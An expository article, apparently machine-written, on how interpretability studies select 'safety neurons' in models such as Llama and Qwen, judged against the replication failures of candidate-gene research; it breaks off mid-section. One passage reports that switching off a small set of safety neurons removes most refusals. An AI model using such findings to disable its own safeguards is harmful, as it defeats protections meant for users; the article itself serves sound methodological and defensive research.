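# The statistical reliability of safety-relevant units selected by harmful-versus-harmless contrasts

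## How safety-relevant units are selected and what is claimed for them

After safety training, large language models such as Llama and Qwen refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and answer most others. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, have looked for the parts of the network that produce the refusals. Several groups report that a small share of the network is responsible for most of this behavior, and they call these parts "safety neurons". To find them, researchers usually run the model on harmful and harmless requests and keep the components whose activity differs most. A claim about safety neurons is worth little until someone has tested statistically whether the same components would be selected with other requests, another random seed or a slightly retrained model.

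### Neurons, activations and units

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the model Llama-2-7B. A stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector by itself. In Llama and Qwen models the MLP computes

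$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, the three $W$s are matrices of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product inside the brackets is a longer list, with 11,008 entries per layer in Llama-2-7B. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number standing there is the neuron's activation on that token. $W_{\text{down}}$ holds one output vector for each neuron, and the layer adds these vectors up after multiplying each by its neuron's activation, so a neuron with an activation near zero contributes almost nothing. Over 32 layers this makes 352,256 neurons.

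*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses that definition, but other papers define the unit differently. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), counts every row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and every row of $W_{\text{up}}$ separately, which gives 1,060,864 candidates in Qwen2.5-7B. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that scores whole attention heads, the parallel sub-parts of an attention layer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) applies contrastive selection to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. "Unit" here means any component of a model that a researcher can score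 and select, including all of these.

A neuron has a separate activation on every token, but ranking neurons requires one number per prompt. Suppose a neuron's activations along a five-token prompt are 0.1, 0.2, 4.0, 0.3 and 0.4. The last token gives 0.4, the average gives 1.0 and the maximum gives 4.0. Zhao and colleagues use the last token in *Tripwire*, because each token in these models attends to earlier ones and the final position can therefore gather the meaning of the whole prompt. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), which contrasts guarded with eager replies to the same message, averages over the tokens of the reply. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the maximum in *NeST*, a method of safety tuning, because harmful intent may be confined to a few words and an average would dilute it. However, a longer prompt gives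 a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so the maximum can differ between two pools of prompts just because the prompts in one are longer.

### The basic procedure

In its plainest form the search has four steps.

1. Collect a pool of harmful prompts and a pool of harmless ones. *Tripwire* uses 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 200 from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.
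2. Run the model on every prompt and record one activation per unit per prompt.
3. For each unit, subtract its average activation on the harmless pool from its average on the harmful pool. This is the unit's mean difference, $\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,H} - \bar a_i^{\,N}$.
4. Rank the units by mean difference and keep the $k$ highest, which is top-k selection.

Some researchers replace the last step with a cut-off. Behrouzi and colleagues, who use a different score (described below), keep the units whose scores are more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for their layer. Top-k selection always returns $k$ units, even when both pools of prompts are harmless.

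A toy case with five units and six prompts shows how much the selection can depend on a single prompt. Prompts H1 to H3 are harmful, N1 to N3 are harmless, and $k$ is 2. The last two columns show the result of replacing H3 with another harmful prompt, H4.

| Unit | H1 | H2 | H3 | N1 | N2 | N3 | Mean difference | H4 | Mean difference with H4 for H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | **2.0** | 3.2 | **2.0** |
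| B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | **1.5** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | **1.3** |
| D | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The top two units are A and B with the original prompts, but A and C with H4. Unit B made the top two only because of one prompt. Perhaps H3 mentioned a poison and B responds to chemistry vocabulary, while H4 asked for a threatening letter. The first ranking didn't show this dependence because it used only the averages.

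### Sampling error, standard error and p-value

The six prompts are a sample from all the harmful and harmless prompts that someone could have written. A unit's mean difference in the sample will miss its mean difference over that larger population by some amount, the sampling error. Nobody can observe the error in a single sample, but the spread of the activations allows an estimate of its typical size, the standard error:

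$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_H^2}{n_H} + \frac{s_N^2}{n_N}}$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations of the unit's activations within each pool, and $n_H$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of prompts. In the toy case with H3, unit B has a mean difference of 1.5 and a standard error of 1.5. Unit C has a smaller mean difference, 1.2, but its standard error is 0.13. The t statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.0 for B and 9.3 for C, so by that measure C should have ranked above B from the start.

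The p-value, calculated from t, is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the unit's true mean difference were zero. It is about 0.42 for B and 0.003 for C. A unit with no true difference between the two populations of prompts would therefore seldom produce a result like C's. This does not mean that C has a 99.7 percent chance of being a safety unit, and the p-value is not evidence about why the populations differ. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent draws, so it would not be valid for twenty paraphrases of one request.

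The standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts. For a unit whose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in both pools, it is 0.82 with three prompts a side and 0.1 with 200. Larger pools therefore guard against accidents like unit B, but they also make very small differences statistically significant. In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues ran a t-test of this kind on every neuron and corrected for the number of tests, since at a threshold of 0.05 a million units with no true difference would otherwise yield about 50,000 hits. They still report that the harmful and benign distributions differ statistically on almost every neuron, so significance alone ruled out few neurons. They then ranked the surviving neurons by the probability that a random harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a random benign one, and kept a fixed number, 1,000 or 2,500 (more for the largest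 model), which they chose themselves rather than derived from the data.

### Other ways of scoring

The best-known findings about safety neurons come from scores other than the plain mean difference, and two of these scores do not require harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues compare two models. They first tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then gave each a round of safety training by a method that only rescales activations and so leaves every neuron's weights as they were. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root mean square of the difference between its activations before and after safety training,

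$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\big)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the replies that the "before" model wrote. With 200 prompts, $T$ was around 40,000. The top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9 and 5.7 percent of the total, became the safety neurons.

Chen and colleagues tested the selected neurons with activation patching. While the model without safety training wrote a reply, they overwrote these neurons' activations, token by token, with those of the safety-trained model. This recovered over 90 percent of the benefit of safety training. On one set of harmful questions, a separate scoring model (lower is safer) gave instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B −2.4, the patched version −12.0 and the fully safety-trained version −11.8. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no such effect, and p-values for the comparison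 ranged from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-6}$. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95 percent. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, still reports that patching about 5 percent of neurons recovers over 90 percent of the safety performance.

This is good evidence that the set matters for safe replies, but weaker evidence that it is specific to safety. The change score picks up anything that safety training altered, including tone and phrasing, and squaring removes the direction of the change. When the same researchers trained a model for helpfulness and scored it in the same way, around 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety and helpfulness sets. They interpret this overlap as explaining why safety and helpfulness trade off against each other, but it could also mean that the score selects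 neurons that change easily under any training on human preferences.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (a different Zhao from the first author of *Tripwire*), define a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix, attention included. A neuron's importance for a query $x$ is the size of the change in the layer's output $h$ when they set the neuron to zero. A safety neuron is one whose importance reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$ on every harmful query in the set $X$:

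$$N_{\text{safe}} = \{\, i : \lVert h_{\setminus i}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

They report that safety neurons make up less than 1 percent of all parameters and sit mostly in the attention parts (77 percent of them in Llama-2-7B-Chat). They also report that safety depends mainly on the first several layers, and that the sets of safety neurons for different languages typically overlap by less than 30 percent. Switching these neurons off removed most refusals and reduced general ability only slightly, while switching off the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. The later paper *Who Transfers Safety?* (ICML 2026), however, reports a very small subset of safety neurons that several languages share.

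Because a neuron must matter for every query, adding queries can only shrink the set. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten queries left 8,912 neurons, 100 left 3,594, 200 left 2,329 and 800 left 2,314. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this plateau that 200 queries are enough. The plateau shows that the size of the set settles within one collection of queries, but a different collection might settle on different neurons. The definition also includes any neuron the model needs to read text of any kind, because it doesn't use harmless queries. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the released code replaces the formula's threshold $\varepsilon$ with a fixed number of top-scoring neurons per matrix for each query, either 1,000 or 2,000 depending on the matrix type.

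*NeST* returns to harmful and harmless prompts but scores all the neurons of a layer jointly. For each layer, Behrouzi and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of activations whether the prompt was harmful. They then standardize the weights within the layer and keep the neurons with unusually large positive ones:

$$z_i = \frac{w_i - \mu}{\sigma_w}, \qquad \text{keep } i \text{ if } z_i > z_{\text{thr}} \text{ and } w_i > 0$$

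Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights, and they tried thresholds of 2, 3 and 4. *Tripwire* objects to this family of methods because a layer has far more neurons than the researcher has prompts, so many different sets of weights separate the prompts equally well. If two neurons carry the same signal, the probe can put the weight on either one or split it between them. A large weight therefore shows that the neuron was useful to one particular classifier, but a neuron with a small weight may still be informative.

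Different scores also select safety neurons in different layers. In versions of Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues find them mainly in the deep layers, Zhao and colleagues (2025) find them in the first several, and *Tripwire* reports a peak at layers 12 to 16 of 32, with almost none in the early layers. The three studies used different kinds of unit and slightly different models, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But "safety neuron" refers to whatever a particular rule selects, and a finding about units selected by one rule may not hold for those selected by another.

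### What the selected sets are for

Most of this work has a practical aim. In selective tuning, developers train only the selected units. With one pass of training on 50 example refusals, SN-Tune, from the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0 percent. *NeST* cut the average attack success rate across ten text models from 44.5 to 1.1 percent. In the same comparison, on harder jailbreaks, SN-Tune averaged 50.4 percent, worse than no tuning, so these results depend a good deal on the test.

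Freezing is the reverse. Developers hold the safety units fixed while they adapt a model to a new task, hoping that its refusals survive. Li and colleagues describe this as a central motive for looking for safety regions. For detection, developers feed the activations of the selected units to a classifier that flags dangerous requests before the model answers. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset using 1,500 safety neurons, and it averaged 79.4 percent accuracy on others. The selected units can also be used to measure changes in a model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) uses a probe to pick neurons in the original model, then tracks how activations at those same positions fall as harmful fine-tuning proceeds.

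These uses rest on different assumptions. A detector requires units that carry information about harm, and it still works if thousands of other units carry the same information. Freezing requires a much stronger assumption, because it fails if refusal also depends on units outside the frozen set.

### Four claims and three replications

The phrase "we found the safety neurons" can stand for any of four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

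1. The unit's average activation differs between these two pools of prompts.
2. The unit responds to harmfulness in general.
3. Changing the unit changes whether the model refuses.
4. This set of units is the place where the model computes refusal.

A mean difference with its standard error can settle the claim about the pools. Showing that a unit responds to harmfulness in general takes more evidence, because harmful and harmless pools usually also differ in topic, length and wording. Unit B in the toy case would pass any test that used enough prompts about poisons. The causal claim requires an intervention such as patching. A correlation cannot support it, however small its p-value, because a unit may respond to harm without anything downstream using that response. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues (2025) both intervened, and their results support the causal claim for each set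 of units as a whole, but not for each of the thousands of units in it.

The fourth is a localization claim. Intervening on one set of units does not establish it, because intervening on another set might have the same effect. Li and colleagues propose three conditions for a meaningful safety region. Changing it should change safety behaviour, changing it should leave other abilities intact, and different safety datasets should lead to the same region. They note that earlier studies had checked the first two conditions to some extent but not the third. In their own tests, the regions found with different datasets had only low to moderate overlap.

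The condition about datasets requires replication, which can use new prompts, new random seeds or fine-tuned models. To vary the prompts, a researcher keeps the model and method and draws another sample of harmful and harmless requests, from the same source or, for a stricter test, from a different one. To vary the seeds, the researcher keeps the prompts and changes the random numbers used in training. These may govern the training of a probe, as in the stability test in *NeST*, or the safety training of the model itself, as in Chen and colleagues' five runs, which is a much larger disturbance. To test fine-tuned models, the researcher selects units in one model and looks for them again after further training. Fine-tuning keeps the numbering, so neuron 4,127 of layer 28 still exists afterwards, and both *NeST* and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* rely on this when they carry positions over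 from the original model. The shared numbering does not show that a new search in the fine-tuned model would select the same neuron.

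## What went wrong with candidate genes

Psychiatric geneticists spent about two decades on claims much like those about safety neurons. They compared people who had a disorder with people who did not, named a few genes that seemed to differ, and built further research on those genes. Much larger studies then failed to find most of the associations. The reasons were mostly statistical, so claims about safety neurons could fail in the same way.

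### Plausible genes and small samples

Human DNA varies between people at many known positions, called variants or polymorphisms. The versions that occur at each position are called alleles. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene that, for biological reasons, may matter for a disease. They then check whether one allele of a variant in that gene is more common among patients than among healthy people. Early studies had to focus on a few variants because measuring the whole genome was too expensive.

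The leading antidepressants of the day acted on neurotransmitters such as serotonin, so genes for those systems seemed logical candidates for depression, according to The Hastings Center's *A Decade’s Worth of Gene-Environment Interaction Studies, in Hindsight*. The favourite was 5-HTTLPR, a variant with a short and a long version in the gene for the protein that transports serotonin. Early studies of its direct effect on depression had conflicting results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues offered a way to reconcile them, reporting that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people who carried the short version. Other researchers had cited that paper more than 8,000 times by 2018, and many of them looked for similar gene-environment interactions.

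### How the findings fared

Early reviews showed that many reported genetic associations were unreliable. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001) pooled 370 studies of 36 associations and found that the first study of an association agreed only modestly with later ones, and often suggested a stronger effect. In *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002), Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues counted over 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 had been observed again at least once, so a single successful replication was weak evidence that an association would replicate consistently.

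In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed the 103 studies of candidate genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009. The median study had 345 participants. Ninety-six percent of the novel findings were significant, compared with 27 percent of the replication attempts. The replication attempts that failed had larger samples than those that succeeded, the opposite of what real effects would produce.

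Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, compared first findings with later meta-analyses, which combine many studies of one question. They counted a significant first finding as replicated if the meta-analysis was also significant in the same direction and the first estimate was at most double the pooled one. Only 1 of 16 genetic findings in psychiatry replicated (6.3 percent), compared with 86.4 percent of cognitive and behavioural findings. The psychiatric genetics sample was small because this comparison used only the firmest meta-analyses, but using all of them gave a similar rate, 3 of 46. Across all the fields they studied, first findings with a p-value below 0.005 were no more reliable than those between 0.005 and 0.05.

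Border and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test for depression, *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. They tested the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies, and registered their main analyses in advance. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. For 16 of the genes, most earlier work had focused on one variant, and they tested each of these variants against up to eight measures, such as lifetime diagnosis and number of episodes. The significance threshold was 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003. In the only result that passed, each copy of a variant in the gene COMT changed the current severity score by 1.7 percent (p = 0.002). Across more than 120 such tests, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.4 results at that threshold, so one is unremarkable.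 No interaction with trauma or hardship passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

Crude measurement of depression can't explain Border and colleagues' result, although defenders of candidate genes had argued that it makes big studies miss real effects. In the same data, childhood trauma, which they also measured by questionnaire, raised the odds of depression by about two thirds ($p < 10^{-200}$). They also retested the 16 strongest variants from an earlier whole-genome scan in a new sample. Three reached significance, in line with the two to seven they had expected given the variants' small effects. In simulations, their sample would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for candidate-gene studies to detect, even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses.

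### Why so many positive results were false

The studies were far too small. The strongest variant in a recent genome-wide study of depression multiplies the odds of the disorder by only 1.044. Border and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 34,100 people to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting this association, at a significance level of 0.05. A study with 345 people would detect it about 6 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent false positive rate for a variant with no effect. Any estimate that did reach significance in the smaller study would be at least seven times too large, an inflation known as the winner's curse.

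Low power does the most damage when few of the tested hypotheses are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of significant results that are true. Let $R$ be the prior odds, meaning the number of real associations divided by the number of absent ones among all those tested. Let $1-\beta$ be the power and $\alpha$ the significance level. For every absent association that researchers test, they get $\alpha$ false positives on average, and the $R$ real ones that go with it yield $(1-\beta)R$ true positives. So

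$$\text{share true} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

Ioannidis applies this to a study of 100,000 variants, of which 10 affect schizophrenia, with 60 percent power. The study finds 6 of the 10. It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,990, or about 5,000, so about 0.12 percent of its significant results are true. The table shows how this share changes with each of the three quantities.

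| Prior odds $R$ | Power | Significance level | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 80% | 0.05 | 62% |
| 1 to 10 | 6% | 0.05 | 11% |
| 1 to 100 | 6% | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 60% | 0.00000005 | 99.9% |

The comparison with other genes by Border and colleagues weakens a possible objection from candidate-gene researchers, that their odds were much better than 1 to 10,000 because they chose genes for good biological reasons. If the famous genes are no more associated with depression than the rest, then biological reasoning had not improved the odds over picking genes at random.

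Researchers also ran many tests and often did not correct for them. Fifteen independent tests at 0.05 give a 54 percent chance of at least one false positive. Researchers could run far more than fifteen, because they could define the gene, the stress and the depression in so many ways. Heininga, Oldehinkel and colleagues (2015), in *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses*, tried these options in one survey of Dutch adolescents. They combined nine measures of depression, ten of childhood adversity and several codings of 5-HTTLPR, in boys, girls and both together, which gave 2,160 tests of loosely one hypothesis. About 170 of these (7.9 percent) were significant, only slightly more than the 5 percent expected by chance, but a researcher who reported just one of them would seem to have confirmed the theory. Ioannidis estimates that if such flexibility turned 10 percent of the would-be negative results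 into positive ones, the share of true results in the schizophrenia example would fall from 0.12 to 0.044 percent.

Some alleles were associated with a disease in the data but had no effect on it. Suppose a sample mixes people of two ancestries, and one group has both more of a certain allele and, for social reasons, more depression. The allele will then look like a risk factor even if it has no effect. Geneticists call this population stratification. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because the groups still differ. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, point out that the true effects of common variants are about as small as these biases, so the two are hard to tell apart.

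Publication bias then hid much of the evidence. Journals and authors prefer positive results, so a meta-analysis of published studies draws on a skewed selection. This may have happened in the literature on 5-HTTLPR and stress. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* lists two early meta-analyses, of 5 and 14 studies, that found no interaction, and a later one of 81 studies that found one with a p-value of 0.0000009. Yet when a collaboration of research groups reanalyzed the original data on 38,802 people, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, the results did not support the 2003 finding.

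### What replaced the approach

Once genotyping became cheap, geneticists no longer had to guess which genes to test. In a genome-wide association study, they test variants across the entire genome and set the significance threshold to match the number of tests. *Failure to Replicate a Genetic Association May Provide Important Clues* (Greene, Penrod and colleagues, 2009) cites an estimate that a scan of people of European descent amounts to about a million tests. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the usual genome-wide threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Kraft and colleagues report threshold estimates between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$, and lower ones for African populations, which are genetically more diverse. They also derive a strict standard from the prior odds. If one variant in 100,000 is truly associated with the trait, the data must be about 300,000 times more probable under a real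 association than under none for the odds to reach 3 to 1 in favour of a real association.

With a strict threshold, small studies miss most real effects. A study with 60 percent power at a threshold of 0.05 has about 0.06 percent power at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and it would need 6.6 times as many people to regain 60 percent power. Geneticists therefore pooled their data in consortia. The depression scan that Border and colleagues used had 135,458 patients and 344,901 controls. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues saw the benefit in neurology and in diseases such as breast cancer, where the samples in first genetic studies grew more than sixfold between 2005 and 2009 and the findings replicated three times as often as earlier ones.

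Many journals also began to require replication, and geneticists became strict about what counts as a replication. In candidate-gene work, one team might report an association with variant A, and the next might find an association with variant B in the same gene and call it a confirmation. Kraft and colleagues describe this as "moving the goalposts". For a replication, they require the same variant, the same direction of effect and the same analysis.

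How much a replication adds also depends on the prior odds. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's formula to several studies of the same question. If at least three out of ten studies are significant and the prior odds are 1 to 10, the probability that the association is real is 90 percent when each study has 80 percent power, and 74 percent when each has 20 percent. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, the same result gives a probability below 1 percent at either level of power. These figures assume that all ten teams publish.

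Requiring replication can lead researchers to reject a real effect that fails to replicate. Greene and colleagues simulated a disease that depends on two variants acting together. In one of their models, changing the second variant's frequency by 0.07 cut the chance of replicating the first variant's effect from 80 to 20 percent.

Some candidate gene findings did replicate. Pjevac, Bon and Dolžan (2026), in *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era*, give the example of CYP2D6 and CYP2C19, which encode enzymes that break down antidepressants. Few steps separate these genes from the outcome, their effects are large, and prescribing guidelines now use both. Even so, the early small studies were inconsistent, and the guidelines came only after replication in large groups of patients.

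### How far the analogy holds for units

A top-k search scores every unit in the model rather than relying on a guess about which neurons matter, so it is more like a genome-wide scan without a threshold than a candidate-gene study. A threshold would be easy to add. For the million or so candidate neurons in *Tripwire*, it would be $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, almost the same as the one geneticists use. But the corrected tests in *Tripwire* ruled out few neurons.

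The true-positive calculation treats each hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification for effects that come in all sizes. If "true" means that a unit's average differs at all between two pools of prompts, almost every unit qualifies and almost every positive result is true, but we learn almost nothing about safety. The calculation becomes informative when "true" means something narrower, such as a response to harmfulness that does not come from topic or wording. Nobody knows the prior odds that a unit meets this narrower definition. If, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B met it, a test with 80 percent power at the 0.05 level would select about 280 of them, along with about 17,600 neurons that did not meet it.

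A closer counterpart to candidate-gene research is a study that examines only the units listed in an earlier paper. Such a study may well find that these famous units respond to harmful prompts, but most of the units it left out might respond too. Scoring the famous units and all the others on the same new data would show whether the famous ones score higher, and the same kind of comparison settled the matter for depression. Reusing a list is reasonable if the list has already passed a strict test. Pjevac and colleagues likewise argue that a modern candidate-gene study should start from genome-wide or similar evidence, fix its analysis beforehand and replicate in an independent group.

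Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over candidate-gene researchers because they can intervene on the units they study. Nobody could swap the long version of 5-HTTLPR for the short one in a living person and see whether depression followed. The patching experiments by Chen and colleagues provide a kind of evidence that the candidate-gene literature never had, but a set of 20,000 neurons could pass such a test even if only a few hundred of them caused the effect and the rest were false positives.

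Genome-wide scans also changed how researchers understand depression. Matthew Keller, a co-author of the 2019 study, says in CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* that depression is heritable but that very many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect. Refusal in a language model might work the same way, with thousands of units contributing a little each, in which case any short list of safety neurons would be somewhat arbitrary. The large set that Chen and colleagues needed is consistent with this, but Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed most refusals by switching off a small share of neurons, which suggests more concentrated effects. Evolution and gradient descent also differ enough that the genetic result is weak evidence about models either way.

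Running prompts also costs much less than recruiting patients. A unit whose mean difference is half a standard deviation has an 80 percent chance of passing the genome-wide threshold with about 320 harmful and 320 harmless prompts, and one research group can run that many in minutes. Low power is therefore much easier to fix for units than it was for genes, but bias is not. Kraft and colleagues warn that even consistent replication may fail to expose a bias that many studies share. If research groups keep drawing their prompts from the same few collections, each new sample will repeat the same differences in topic and wording, which are the counterpart of population stratification.

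## Choosing the prompts to compare

A mean difference reflects every way the two pools of prompts differ on average. When the pools come from different collections, like the two Zhao and colleagues compared in *Tripwire*, they usually differ in topic, length, wording and format. The model also behaves differently on the two pools, refusing most of the harmful requests and answering most of the harmless ones.

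To a first approximation these contributions add up. Let $z_j$ be some property of a prompt, such as its length, and let $\beta_{ij}$ be the change in unit $i$'s activation when that property rises by one. Then

$$\Delta_i \approx \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,\big(\bar z_j^{\,H} - \bar z_j^{\,N}\big)$$

Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.05 per token of prompt length and doesn't depend on whether the prompt is harmful. If the harmful prompts are ten tokens longer on average, the unit's mean difference is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, that gives a t statistic of 5 for 200 prompts in each group and about 16 for 2,000. New prompts from the same two sources would differ in length by the same amount, so the result would replicate nearly every time. Statisticians call this confounding, and population stratification in genetics is an example.

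### How much the sources matter

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The probes were over 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same sources but often failed on prompts from other sources. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca classified only 29 percent of HarmBench prompts as harmful. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts of words and short phrases instead of a language model's activations, scored above 95 percent on most of the same pairs of sources.

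GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, turning a request to make a bomb into a request to make bread, for example. The probes labelled 63 to 92 percent of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the error rate fell to between 0 and 17 percent. The probes had learned to rely on phrasing even though three of the models could recognize harm, classifying the original prompts correctly at least 96 percent of the time when asked directly.

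Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same problem in individual units. Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, and retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

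In Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost at least half their weight or changed sign when a single dataset was left out. In Gemma-3-27B, 22 of 50 did. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and with other cut-offs the share in Llama ranges from 14 to 56 percent. Six of the 14 Llama features fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a plain contrast could easily have selected them.

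A study of reasoning suggests that the problem is not limited to safety. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 features that differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of these features became at least somewhat more active when the researchers inserted a few typical words or phrases into ordinary text. They examined 248 of the remaining features, and for each one a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Even a fairly good detector might fail this test, because the language model had up to ten attempts per feature.

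### Matched pairs

In a matched design, every harmful prompt has a harmless partner that resembles it closely, and the researcher averages the differences within pairs. Whatever the partners share cancels out, which is why Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used matched pairs to audit methods of selecting neurons. Matching also reduces noise. If the activations have standard deviation $s$ in both pools and correlation $r$ between partners, then with $n$ pairs

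$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $s = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.045. Unmatched pools would need 1,000 prompts each to reach the same standard error.

How much cancels depends on how the two prompts in a pair differ. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, with minimal rewrites by a language model. One pair changes a script that exploits software vulnerabilities into a script that identifies them, so the topic and sentence structure stay the same. Another changes a bomb "or other explosive device" into a cake "or other dessert device", which keeps only the sentence structure and produces a request that hardly any real user would make. A unit that responds to explosives, or to odd phrasing, would show a difference on that pair. If every pair changes different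 words, a unit that responds to one particular word will affect few pairs and probably drop out of the ranking, but a unit that responds to violent vocabulary in general will remain.

Strict matching also leaves fewer prompt pairs to analyze. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) started with 75 media and entertainment requests involving children and made versions containing an alarming word such as "vulgar". Part of the analysis required the two versions to line up token by token, and only 51 pairs did.

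Researchers can instead match the harmful and harmless pools as wholes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) began with 161,430 harmful prompts and trained a word-frequency classifier to tell them from harmless ones. It kept the half that the classifier separated least well, repeated this over several rounds, and had 13,527 prompts left after further filtering. This removes most differences in vocabulary but not differences in word order. It also favours harmful prompts that look harmless, and the units that respond to those may not be the ones that respond to a blunt request.

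Even if the harmful and harmless prompts match perfectly in topic and wording, comparing them confounds harmfulness with refusal, because a safety-trained model will usually refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest, a test set for excessive refusal, contains harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. A unit that responds to the word "kill" should be about as active on that question as on a question about murder. Adding such prompts to the harmless pool therefore lowers the ranking of units that respond to particular words. The probes in *False Sense of Security* needed this check. Wang and colleagues found that the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts.

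The check covers only the words included in the test, and it provides little evidence about format or length. It is also hard to interpret when the model refuses one of these prompts, because high activation might then come from the word, from the model misclassifying the request as harmful, or from the refusal itself. To tell these causes apart, the researcher has to record how the model replied to each prompt.

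### Crossing harmfulness with refusal

The usual contrast compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers. A two-by-two design adds harmful prompts that it answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. The effect of harmfulness on a unit is then the harmful-minus-harmless difference, calculated separately for refused and answered prompts and averaged. The effect of refusal is the refused-minus-answered difference, calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts and averaged. Here are three invented units:

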